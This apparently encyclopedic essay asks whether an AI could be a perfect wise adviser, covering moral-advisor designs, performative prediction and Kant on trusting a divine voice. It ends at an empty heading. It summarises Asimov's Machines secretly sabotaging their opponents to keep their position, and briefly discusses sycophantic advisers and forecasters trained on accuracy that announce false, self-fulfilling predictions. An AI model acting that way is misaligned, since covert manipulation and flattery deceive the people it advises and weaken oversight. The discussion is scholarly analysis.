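# Could an artificial intelligence be a perfect wise adviser to humanity?

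## What a perfect adviser would have to be

Moral philosophy, the theory of knowledge and the design of artificial intelligence (AI) all bear on whether a machine could advise people, or humanity as a whole, as well as a perfectly wise mentor would. Fiction writers took up the question around 1950, decades before any machine could hold a conversation.

An artificial intelligence could know far more than any human being, including every fact about a decision, and still give bad advice to the people who have to live with the result. For example, a woman might ask it whether she should leave her husband after nineteen years of marriage. A government might ask it whether to build a dam that would supply electricity to two provinces but flood a valley where eleven thousand people live.

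### Adviser, oracle and ruler

An adviser recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to the person advised. A mentor is an adviser who also tries to improve the person. A tool, such as a calculator or a flood model, carries out the step its user has chosen without assessing whether the user should take it. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to augment human thinking, treat AI advisers as the next step after tools such as satellite navigation. Their examples of existing AI advisers include systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis and "robo-advisors" that help with financial planning.

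An oracle answers questions and volunteers nothing. If the government asked an oracle how much power the dam would yield and how fast silt would fill the reservoir, it would get two correct figures but might never learn that a cable from a neighbouring country would make the dam pointless. The physicist Leo Szilard saw this weakness in human science advice. The narrator of his story *The Voice of the Dolphins* suspects that President Eisenhower's science advisers, whom Washington wanted "on tap but not on top", gave wrong answers because politicians had asked them the wrong questions.

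In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) describe a form of rule by machine that they call exhaustive enhancement. People would do the right thing by obeying a system with better moral judgement than theirs, either because a brain implant directs their actions or because the system punishes anyone who deviates. Lara and Deckers reject the idea, partly because it would fix morality at one moment and rule out moral progress, and partly because people who stop making moral decisions become worse at making them.

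Systems that act for their users are something between an adviser and a ruler. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. An assistant that hires the divorce lawyer has done more than advise, even if the woman told it to. People can also remove the distinction themselves, since a government that builds whatever the machine recommends makes the decision in name only. How much decision-making people should hand over in this way is already disputed.

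### Five conditions

A perfect adviser would have to know the facts, know the interests of the person it advises, have good will, be intelligible, and be trusted with good reason. An adviser could fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other four.

A perfect adviser must know the relevant facts. Suppose the machine advising on the dam understands what the country needs, and its recommendation serves nothing else. The ministers can follow its reasons, and its thirty years of good forecasts give them grounds to rely on it. It recommends building, but nobody has ever surveyed the fault below the eastern end of the site, and the wall cracks in the first winter. The ministers had good grounds for trusting the machine and were still misled, so trust cannot replace knowledge of the facts.

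A person's interests are what is good for her, which may differ from what she asks for or wants at the moment. Suppose an AI adviser knows everything about a woman's marriage that a camera, a bank statement or a psychologist's file could record. It correctly predicts that she would report being more content in five years if she left her husband, so it advises her to leave. If the most important thing in her life is something that contentment does not measure, such as keeping her promise to stand by him when he is sick, the advice is bad even though every fact behind it is right. Philosophers disagree about what could make such a thing good for her. Ideal-adviser theories, one family of views, hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want.

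Good will means that the adviser aims its advice at the person's interests and at nothing that conflicts with them. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users toward choices that favour the company or its business partners. The firm behind the woman's adviser might, for example, earn a commission from divorce lawyers. The adviser could then tell her in clear sentences to leave, even though it has everything it needs to work out that she would do better to stay. She would believe it because a regulator had certified it and her friends had had good experiences with it, and she could not have seen anything wrong.

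Advice must also be something people can understand and use. The best plan for the river might be a dam whose forty gates open and close by a rule with several thousand terms, too complex for any engineer to state or any operator to follow. The ministers would have every reason to believe the plan is right, but they could not carry it out. If they gave the machine control of the gates, it would be running the river rather than advising on it. Erler and Müller say an adviser should also give a detailed justification for each recommendation, though they admit this may be hard to achieve given how AI systems work.

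The last requirement is warranted trust, which means that the person advised must have good grounds, available to her, for relying on the adviser. Suppose the machine is honest, clear, and right about both the facts and the woman's good, but she came across it only yesterday. It has no track record she can check, and four other programs, just as fluent, have given her four other answers. If she follows the right one, she is lucky, because she had no good grounds for choosing it over the others.

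A perfect adviser would not have to ensure that people act on its advice. Someone can understand and believe perfect advice but lack the will to follow it, and the fault then lies with the person, not the adviser.

Three works of fiction each test one condition in more depth than a short case can. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), supercomputers called the Machines manage the world's economy, and small errors in their output hurt members of a movement that opposes them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, concludes that the Machines make these errors deliberately and secretly to protect their own position, because humanity's peace and prosperity depend on them. The story tests the condition of good will, since the Machines serve humanity as a whole but work against some of the people they guide.

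Szilard's story, published in a 1961 collection, is a test case for warranted trust. Dolphins of superhuman intelligence advise the world through a research institute in Vienna. Their scientific discoveries earn them such prestige that the United Nations General Assembly adopts a proposal of theirs that most people consider unrealistic. Yet the one document that reveals their political aims shows a sense of humour very like that of the man who wrote it. According to a review in New Times, the story ends with a virus killing the dolphins and a fire destroying the records of their advice.

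Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) raises the question of whether people could understand such an adviser. The book consists largely of lectures by a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war. Lem wrote that he wanted Golem to ponder topics slightly beyond the limits of human thought. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026), Golem tells a 22-year-old doctoral student, "You will become a computer", and the narrator has to explain that this meant, more or less, that the young man would become somebody.

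### Two designs for a moral adviser

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would show people which of their options best fits their own moral principles. They start from the observation that people often fall short of standards they themselves accept. For example, someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin because she does not know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents will go.

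Their model is the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, is free of passion, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal person. On his account, calling an act right means roughly that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. Unlike the observer, the software would have no morality of its own beyond a few basic limits. Its recommendations would all take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

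In this proposal, a panel of moral experts first installs filters that make the software refuse, for example, to advise on killing or stealing. The user then supplies her principles by stating them, choosing a ready-made set (such as a Catholic or utilitarian one), or answering questions about particular situations, from which the software works out rules that suit her. When she faces a decision, the software gathers the facts that her principles make relevant and estimates the consequences of each option. If she is a strict utilitarian, it judges the options only by those consequences; otherwise it also considers duties or religious rules. It returns the option that complies best with her principles and can also rank the others, but she makes the decision.

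A user may not like the software's answer. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a utilitarian whom the software tells to give half of his income to charity. He might decide to give a third instead, or he might conclude that utilitarianism asks too much and change his theory. They count this as a strength of the design because it pushes people toward reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles fit their judgements about particular cases.

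The design does best on knowledge of the facts. It doesn't fully account for the woman's interests, because the software works from her moral principles, and living up to them can harm her badly. If she has entered the rule that marriage is for life, the software will advise her to stay, no matter how staying affects her.

The main objection, from Lara and Deckers, is that users who have chosen their values only have to accept or reject the result, without needing to understand how it follows from those values. The system also does little to make users question the values themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu can reply that surprising results will prompt users to do so. Lara and Deckers expect this to happen rarely, because people are reluctant to change their values, especially when they believe that a reliable machine supports the decision. Their doubt seems right for ordinary cases, since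 a machine that correctly applies a bad principle will mostly give answers that look fine to the person who holds it.

Their own proposal is an assistant that questions the user, in the manner of Socrates. The user always gives the first and last answers. In between, the machine checks whether the facts support what she has said, whether her key words have a clear meaning, whether her argument is valid, and how her conclusion compares with ethical theory and common opinion. It can warn her that she has slept too little to make an important decision, and it can advise her on how to carry out a decision once she has made it. If the woman said that her marriage had failed, the assistant might ask what she meant by "failed", whether that was her last reason, and whether she had noticed a contradiction between two of her statements.

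An older teaching program illustrates the method. It presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program periodically asked them whether the doctors should grant his request, then showed them material that might change their minds.

Lara and Deckers prefer questions to recommendations because they care more about how the user develops than about whether she gets any particular decision right. A user who had to defend her reasons would have learned to reason even if the machine later stopped working, while one who had only received recommendations might then decide no better than before. Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI can outdo human moral instruction only if it increases people's capacity to decide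 for themselves.

However, a questioner can lead people only as far as their own abilities allow. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, give the example of two friends thinking of going for a walk. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she defers to him, adopting his judgement because it is his. If he points at the window instead, she can see for herself, which they call learning by inspiration. They favour Socratic assistants because they think that inspiration improves people's moral motives and that mere telling does not. But they grant that inspiration is limited by the learner's patience, knowledge and ability, while deference can take people well beyond what they could check. This limit may matter little when the woman is working out what she owes her husband. With the dam, it removes almost all of the adviser's value, because the government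 consulted the machine to learn what its own people could not work out, and no series of questions will bring a minister to see for himself how sediment will move over eighty years.

In practice the Socratic assistant would make claims as well as ask questions. One of the sample questions is "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", and a user who drops the assertion in response is taking the machine's word. Lara and Deckers also suggest that people will trust an assistant more if its personality resembles theirs. That is probably true, but it would make people rely on the assistant more without giving them better reason to.

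In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) keep the questioning approach but propose using several AI mentors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition, so that no single outlook shapes the user. This guards against a hidden slant in any one adviser. But when, say, a Stoic and a Confucian mentor disagree, the user still has to decide which to believe.

### Advisers for humanity

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, thinks on a larger scale and argues that AI advisers could help humanity to see a catastrophe coming and avert it. The danger he has in mind is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress speeds up beyond control. His argument rests on three premises:

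- People turn to AI systems as advisers and trust them.
- The trust is well placed, because the advisers consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves.
- The advisers share enough common ground for different advisers, and the people they advise, to trust one another's reasoning.

Goldhaber concludes that if all of these conditions hold, the advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it were a real danger, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning.

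He sketches two ways this might happen. In one, everybody has a truthful adviser and knows that nearly everybody else has one too. Each person can then infer that others are reaching the same conclusion, and an opinion that a large majority openly shares becomes strong enough to halt the race. In the other, all governments receive good strategic advice. They come to understand the game they are in, including the incentive to sabotage one another's AI systems, and the advisers suggest hardware and institutions that would let each government verify what the others are doing.

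The argument depends mostly on the step from shared knowledge to coordination, which looks like its weakest part. Advice helps when governments race because they misjudge the danger or one another. It helps much less when a government understands the danger and still expects to gain by pressing on while the others hold back. Verification and penalties could change that calculation, but an adviser can only recommend them, since imposing them would make it a ruler.

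Most of Goldhaber's own reasons for doubt concern good will and warranted trust. AI systems tend to flatter users at the expense of accuracy, a problem called sycophancy, so advisers may entrench what each user already believes. Companies that build AI have a motive to slant its advice to play down worries about catastrophe. Many groups will say that their AI is truthful, and it may be too hard to tell which are right. He also rejects building advisers to promote a particular policy, because an answer that the makers had written in advance would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

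### What exists in late 2026

Parts of this already exist. In 2024 Gabriel and colleagues expected that people would turn to AI assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals, and as of December 2026 many people do ask language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, for such guidance. The strongest models answer in plain prose on nearly any subject, often at a specialist's level. They also carry out long pieces of work on their own and do original mathematics. Researchers have begun to build moral advisers too, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several language models. Broad factual knowledge and understandable advice are therefore largely available, although a clear sentence may still rest on reasoning that nobody can inspect. Knowledge of interests, good will and warranted trust are much less assured. The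 woman cannot tell from a fluent answer whether the company behind it has served her interests or its own.

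## Infinite wisdom and what it could not know

People who picture a perfect adviser often credit it with infinite wisdom, as believers do with God. The phrase blurs information, intelligence and wisdom, though an adviser can have one without another. Information is facts, such as the river's flow on every day since 1900. Intelligence is the ability to work out answers from those facts, such as how high the reservoir would stand after a wet spring. Wisdom is the ability to handle problems that are ambiguous, uncertain or about what matters, and it includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. A ministry can own every flow record but employ nobody who can model the river, and a brilliant modeller can get the water level right without ever thinking to ask what losing their graveyards would mean to the families in the valley.

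### What wisdom consists of

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because its goals conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale, because nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or because finding the best answer would take more computing power than anyone has.

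On this account, published in its final form in 2026, wise people use object-level strategies to produce possible answers. These include rules of thumb ("avoid the worst-case scenario"), stories about how a situation arose and where it might lead, and formal procedures such as a medical risk score. These strategies often conflict, as proverbs about caution and speed do. People therefore also need metacognitive strategies to manage their thinking by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting answers and checking whether the result makes sense.

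One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms (intellectual humility) and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history (perspective seeking). She considers whether his knowledge fits this unusual case (context adaptability) and finally adopts his view (epistemic deference). The other two metacognitive strategies are imagining several ways events could unfold and balancing the interests of everyone involved.

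Johnson and colleagues think AI is weakest at this sort of metacognition, because language models often misjudge how strong their evidence is and make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Models have improved a good deal since the researchers finished the article in December 2025, so this weakness may be smaller now, but it is hard to measure in any case. The researchers suggest giving models new, detailed social dilemmas and scoring the reasoning as well as the answer, but they think no test can replace real-world experience of a system.

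Most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for other people, which overlaps with good will. An adviser could have the other parts of wisdom without that concern. For example, it could be superb at handling uncertainty and use that skill to serve the interests of the divorce lawyers.

### The objection from practical wisdom

For Aristotle, practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole, and people acquire it by living and making decisions. Groff and Symons (2023) take Aristotle's practically wise person as a moral ideal and ask whether a machine could, in principle, make the same judgement calls.

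One reason for doubt comes from Aristotle, who expected a virtuous person to act knowingly, to choose the act for its own sake and to act from a stable character. A statistical model trained on a million court records might learn how much weight good judges give to a first offence, and might give the same sentences they would, without doing any of these things. The woman deciding about her marriage may not care, provided the advice is right. She has more reason to care if her case is unlike any in the records. A person who understands why a promise matters can apply that understanding to a new situation, whereas a model that has only matched past verdicts may have no basis for advising her. It is disputed whether today's systems only match past verdicts, and their original work in mathematics suggests that they do more than match past examples, at least in that field.

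Another worry is about the people who receive the advice. Yang's *Against Moral Deference* attributes it to the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who argue that people live well partly by exercising practical judgement, which they gain and keep only by using it on particular cases. Statistical systems are taking over many of those cases, including loans, hiring and criminal sentences, so people will lose practical wisdom even if the systems decide more fairly than people did.

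They compare this with the case of Lois Forer, an American judge. A man who had lost his job robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun, and Forer gave him eleven months, less than the legal minimum, and let him work during the day. A higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it, then resigned because the rules had taken away the part of judging she valued.

Critics can answer that the people a decision affects matter more than the person making it. Someone refused a loan because of an official's prejudice gains more from a fair algorithm than the official loses by getting less practice. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that people care about being able to judge as well as about outcomes. Their reply is much stronger when the woman is deciding about her own marriage than when an official is deciding about somebody else's loan.

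People could also form their own judgement first and treat any disagreement with the machine as a reason to reconsider. This would keep them in practice, but it takes discipline, and someone who finds she was wrong in nearly every disagreement will be tempted to stop judging for herself first. Yang is more hopeful and argues that artificial moral agents could help to cultivate practical wisdom under the right accountability structure. These arguments concern how advice affects people and set no limit on what an adviser could know.

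### Chaos and computation

An adviser that knew everything knowable would have less use for some of Daphne's strategies, since it would never need a junior colleague to tell it the patient's history. It would still need wisdom to deal with conflicts between values and with any facts it could not know.

Some of those facts concern chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they make the forecast useless. If an error in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days, and instruments a million times more precise would extend it by forty days. Greater intelligence would help little, because the measurements lack the necessary information. The adviser could not tell the ministers whether the river will flood on a given day eleven years from now, but it could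 tell them how often floods of each height occur, which is what they need to know to decide how high to build the wall. Chaos therefore rules out many predictions but limits advice less, since a good plan often works across the whole range of possible weather.

Other problems have answers that would take too long to compute. If each of the dam's forty gates is either open or shut, there are about 1.1 trillion possible settings at any moment. There are roughly 10¹²⁰ plans that reset the gates every hour for ten hours, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could try them all, but a clever planner doesn't have to, because water behaves regularly and most plans are obviously bad. The practical difficulty of a problem therefore depends on whether it has shortcuts like these. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for the large class of problems that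 computer scientists call NP-hard.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from 2025, argues along these lines against the hope that superintelligence will solve humanity's great problems. A system as capable as possible in every respect would need enormous amounts of computing power and time, so its answer to climate change might arrive too late. A useful system would have to be more limited, and good at telling relevant information from irrelevant. The draft adds that nobody knows how to build either kind, and that existing systems have surprising gaps in their abilities. It also notes that problems such as climate change require many parties to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to be effective, affordable, quick and morally acceptable to all, and it may not exist.

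The results of 2026 count against the part of this case that concerns ability and time. OpenAI's models needed neither maximal intelligence nor geological time to prove the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They proved it on October 18, and the proof was in Lean, a proof-checking language, a day later, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

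Another result from the same month supports the existence of computational limits. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an OpenAI system. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. No adviser, however intelligent, will therefore have a fast method that does better on all cases of those problems, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

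The draft's point about coordination still holds, because a treaty, unlike a proof, needs consent. An adviser that found an excellent treaty would have to wait for governments to sign it.

### Choices with no determinate answer

An adviser might also lack an answer because none exists. Suppose the woman is choosing between keeping her promise to a sick husband and taking up the work abroad that she gave up at twenty-five, and neither seems better to her. If the options were exactly equal in value, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary, ought to settle the matter. It doesn't, which suggests that neither option is better and that they are not equal either. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded from cases like this that some options cannot be compared. Ruth Chang argues that they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls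 being "on a par".

A sceptic will say that the woman doesn't know which life is better, and that her indifference to the salary reflects this ignorance. An adviser with complete knowledge would know which life was better, if either was. If neither was, it could not give her the verdict she came for, even though it was missing no fact. It could still rule out options worse than both, correct her mistakes about each and tell her that she may reasonably choose either.

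People would find it hard to tell that honest answer from an evasive one. A less scrupulous adviser could score staying at 71 and leaving at 68, and many people would find the numbers more helpful. Governments face the same temptation when they weigh electricity for two provinces against the homes of eleven thousand people. An economist can convert both into money, using what people accept as compensation, and officials do need some way to decide. But if the goods share no scale, the exchange rate reflects somebody's decision about what matters, and the adviser should say so. Some choices also change what the person wants, which makes it even less clear whose scale to use.

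### Forecasts that change the outcome

An adviser may be unable to announce even settled, easily computed facts without changing them. A self-affecting forecast is a prediction whose announcement changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there, and they fill the road.

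The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with authority and reach would change the economy it described. If he was right, a perfect adviser would face this problem in its worst form, because nobody's forecasts would carry more authority.

Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, writing about prices. Herbert Simon replied the same year, writing about election polls that help the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no influence on events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could come true despite its influence.

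Suppose the adviser announces that a share p of people will do something, and let R(p) be the share who actually do it after hearing the announcement. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. Suppose also that R is continuous, so that a small change in the announcement produces only a small change in behaviour. Because a share can't be below 0 or above 1, the gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. The gap changes smoothly between these two values, so it must equal zero for some p, and a forecast of that p comes true even after everyone has heard it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

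The theorem guarantees at least one correct announcement, but there may be more than one. Suppose an adviser announces that a share p of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, and a share 3p² − 2p³ then does. Predicting a small run reassures depositors, while predicting a large one frightens them.

| Announced share | Share that withdraws |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
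| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 80% | 89.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

Setting 3p² − 2p³ equal to p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the correct forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1. The adviser can truthfully announce that nobody will withdraw, that half will or that everybody will. Whichever it announces will happen, so its choice of forecast also decides whether the bank survives. Accuracy gives it no reason to prefer any of the three. If it chooses 0 because a bank run would hurt the depositors, it is acting out of good will, since knowledge of the facts could not have settled the choice. Staying silent would not be neutral either if depositors took silence as bad news.

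An adviser's confidential answer to one depositor hardly affects the bank, but an AI system that gives forty million depositors the same answer has in effect made a public forecast, even though each conversation is private.

The 1954 result has met several objections. Simon's proof treats the share of people as a continuous quantity, although real populations contain a whole number of people, which matters little for a large bank but a lot for a committee of five. A more serious objection, which *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) attributes to Henshel (1995) and other critics, is that real social reactions are not continuous and the theorem therefore rarely applies. For example, depositors might stay calm at every figure up to 30 percent and panic at 31. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically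 correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Economists in the 1980s also studied the problem of having too many answers through "sunspot" equilibria, in which an economy could settle into any of several outcomes, depending on a signal that has no bearing on its real resources.

### Forecasting machines that steer

Machine-learning researchers revived the subject in 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a loop in which developers fit a model to data and the model's use then changes the data. When a bank scores credit risk, for instance, its customers may alter their finances to raise their scores, until the scores no longer predict anything.

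Developers usually respond by retraining the model on the new data. In the bank example, if the adviser first announces that 40 percent will withdraw, 35 percent do, so it announces 35 percent the next time. Its later forecasts are 28, 20, 10 and 3 percent, and they end at zero. If it had started at 60 percent, they would have climbed to 100. A forecast of 50 percent would be correct, but after even a slight error, retraining moves the forecasts further away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem under which retraining always reaches a single stable forecast, provided people react weakly enough to the model. In this simple case, that means a one-point change in the forecast must always change the outcome by less than one point. The depositors react too strongly, because near 50 percent each point changes the outcome by about a point and a half.

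A model that has stabilised in this way appears accurate on the data it helped produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, because developers would observe nothing there that counts against the model. They distinguish between reducing a model's errors by learning how people behave and reducing them by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

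Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasts that look good by a form of calibration are always available, even when a small change in the forecast makes people's reactions jump. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days when she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Perdomo requires this to hold within many groups of cases as well as overall, and after the forecast has had its effect. His method starts with an algorithm that stays calibrated against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. It runs this algorithm for n rounds on real people, then makes each new forecast with a rule drawn at random from those rounds. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary statistics.

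He also proved that such forecasts can be worthless. In the bank example, if the adviser announces that half of the depositors will withdraw, half do, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But it doesn't indicate which depositors will withdraw, and its average squared error for each person is 1/4, the highest that any announced share would produce. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to zero. So the ministers cannot tell from calibration whether their adviser has found the best or the worst of the possible truths.

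Rewarding the adviser for accuracy can also lead it to make false forecasts when those forecasts affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines reward schemes under which a forecaster with no influence does best by stating its honest probability. When the forecast does have influence, these schemes can fail to reward honesty, and under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the real probability after it is announced. Suppose that announcing a chance p of a strike makes its real chance 0.1 + 0.8p. The only correct forecast is one half, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces that a strike is certain, the real chance rises to 90 percent and the expected error falls to 0.1. Announcing that a strike is impossible lowers the chance to 10 percent and gives the same error. A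 system trained only to keep its errors small would therefore announce that a strike is either certain or impossible, and its training would give it no reason to choose the forecast that makes a strike less likely.

The strength of these effects outside the models is much less certain. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) looks at prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and the price serves as a public forecast. A candidate's rising price could help the forecast come true by attracting donors, or help make it wrong if the favourite's supporters stay at home or the other side mobilises. Researchers have not yet been able to isolate the effect of the price, because donors, journalists and campaign staff react to polls and debates at the same time.

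### Telling a person what he will do

The 1954 theorem does not help with a single stubborn listener. Suppose a teacher announces whether a pupil will raise his hand, and the pupil always does the opposite. Either announcement would be false. An adviser could know exactly what the pupil will do, and could write it in a sealed envelope or tell his mother, but could not truthfully tell him.

A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by announcing probabilities. Suppose the pupil raises his hand whenever the announced chance is below 50 percent and keeps it down otherwise. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 49.9 and 50.1 percent, the hand will go up about half the time, as forecast. The forecasts are excellent by any test that treats those two numbers as nearly the same, which is how Perdomo's result can cover reactions that change abruptly with the forecast. But everyone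 in the classroom who hears the number knows for certain whether the pupil will raise his hand.

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that something similar holds for people who aren't stubborn. Suppose the woman's brain works as mechanically as a clock and any change in her beliefs is also a change in her brain. An adviser examines her brain and predicts in full detail what it will do when she decides about her marriage. If she hears the prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the prediction was based on. The adviser might instead look for a prediction that would be accurate if she believed it. But that prediction would describe a brain that had accepted it, so it would be inaccurate if she rejected it, and she would not be mistaken to do so. MacKay concluded that before she chooses,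 no complete prediction exists that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, although observers who kept silent could still have one that was correct for them.

MacKay thought that this left room for free choice in a mechanical brain. That is doubtful, since the observers could also predict whether she would believe what she was told. His argument is more convincing as a limit on advice, though it applies fully only to predictions detailed enough to include her beliefs. If she would stay with her husband no matter what anyone told her, the adviser could say so and be right. When her choice depends on what she hears, the adviser should not predict it, but can tell her what would happen if she stayed and if she left, since neither statement depends on which she chooses.

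Michael Scriven, a philosopher of science, tried to show that some people would be unpredictable even to an adviser that kept its forecast secret. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he imagined a person who wants above all to do something other than what a predictor expects. The predictor has all the data, all the laws of nature and enough computing power, but nothing prevents the person from having them too. If he does, he can repeat the predictor's calculation, discover the forecast and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that the predictor must fail, even if every human action is determined.

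David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the gap in Scriven's argument a year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). To forecast what the person will do, the predictor has to follow his calculation, so it needs more computing the more he does. The same holds for the person, who has to copy the predictor's calculation. Suppose each needs one step more than the other. If the person has 1,000 steps, the predictor can manage with 1,001, but the person would then need 1,002. Either could have enough against a given opponent, but no pair of numbers gives enough to both. Scriven's argument requires both to have enough at once, and he had not shown that this is possible.

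The reply still allows an adviser to predict anyone it can out-compute, as long as it keeps the forecast to itself. The pupil could not keep up with such a machine unaided, but he might with an equally powerful machine of his own. Neither side could then count on predicting the other. Two governments with equally capable advisers would be in that position if each were trying to surprise the other.

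## A man with God as his mentor

Suppose a farmer hears a voice that offers to advise him for the rest of his life. The speaker knows everything, including what is good for the farmer, and its only aim in advising him is his good. One autumn it tells him to sell his farm before spring and move to the coast.

We assume that this mentor meets three of the five conditions: knowledge of the facts, knowledge of the man's interests, and good will. If the advice still doesn't help the man, then either he cannot understand it, he lacks good reason to trust it, or the problem is in the man himself.

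In this thought experiment, good will means that God's advice to the man never works against him. This is a stricter requirement than perfect goodness, because a God who cares for everyone might have an excellent reason to ruin one farmer for the sake of a thousand other people.

### Whose voice it is

Judaism, Christianity and Islam all praise Abraham for his readiness to sacrifice his son when he believed God had commanded it. Immanuel Kant thought he should have refused. In *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct*, Palmquist and Rudisill (2009) present Kant's case as a criminal prosecution and then defend Abraham.

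Kant argued that even if God spoke to someone, that person could never know it was God. Human senses detect only finite things, so they cannot tell something infinite from something merely enormous. Palmquist and Rudisill compare this to standing between the rails of a track. A track a thousand miles long and an endless one would both seem to shrink to the same vanishing point. Similarly, a voice that knew a thousand times more than any scholar would sound to the farmer exactly like one that knew everything, and a devil or a hallucination might sound the same.

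But a person can sometimes be sure that a voice is *not* God's. In Kant's view, if the voice commands something contrary to the moral law, the hearer must treat it as an illusion, however majestic it seems. Kant thought Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his good son, but was not and never could be certain that the apparition was God.

*What Did Abraham Actually Know?* (Bernard, 2015) quotes a related point from Kant, who asks whether an inquisitor about to put a heretic to death is really as sure of the revealed doctrine, and of its meaning, as a person must be before daring to destroy a human being because of it. This suggests that the certainty a hearer needs depends on the harm he would do if wrong. The farmer could reasonably trust the voice about when to sow barley, since a mistake would ruin one harvest, long before he could trust it about anything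 like Abraham's case.

He could also test it. If the voice predicted every hailstorm for ten years, he would have strong evidence that it knew a great deal about hail, but much weaker evidence of its good will, because a devil planning a single betrayal would answer honestly until that day. People in scripture tend to rely on someone else's judgement instead. The young Samuel thinks the voice he hears is human until a priest tells him it is God's. In one account of Muhammad's first vision, his wife reasons that a man so good and just could not have fallen for a demon's trick, and she consults an older Christian acquaintance, who agrees. But the priest and the acquaintance also have only human senses.

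Kant's moral test is only as good as the conscience of the person who applies it. A slave owner who sincerely believes that freeing his slaves would rob his children will conclude that a voice telling him to free them cannot be God's, and he will reject the best advice he ever gets. Kant could reply that the man is reasoning badly about a law every rational person can grasp. That may be so, but a man who reasons badly about morality is the kind who needs a mentor. The test still seems worth having for commands as terrible as the one Abraham received, where wrongly obeying is much worse than wrongly refusing.

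Søren Kierkegaard defended Abraham by arguing that faith can take a believer beyond ethics. Palmquist and Rudisill try to acquit him on Kant's own terms. They argue that in the Jewish scriptures, Abraham believed his son Isaac could not really die, because God had promised him a great nation of descendants through Isaac, who had no children yet. Abraham tells his servants that he and Isaac will both come back. He had also argued with God to save the city of Sodom, yet he says nothing for his own son. This may clear him of intending murder, but it doesn't help him recognise the speaker, because the promise that reassured him came from the same voice whose identity is in doubt.

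### Reasons he has no concepts for

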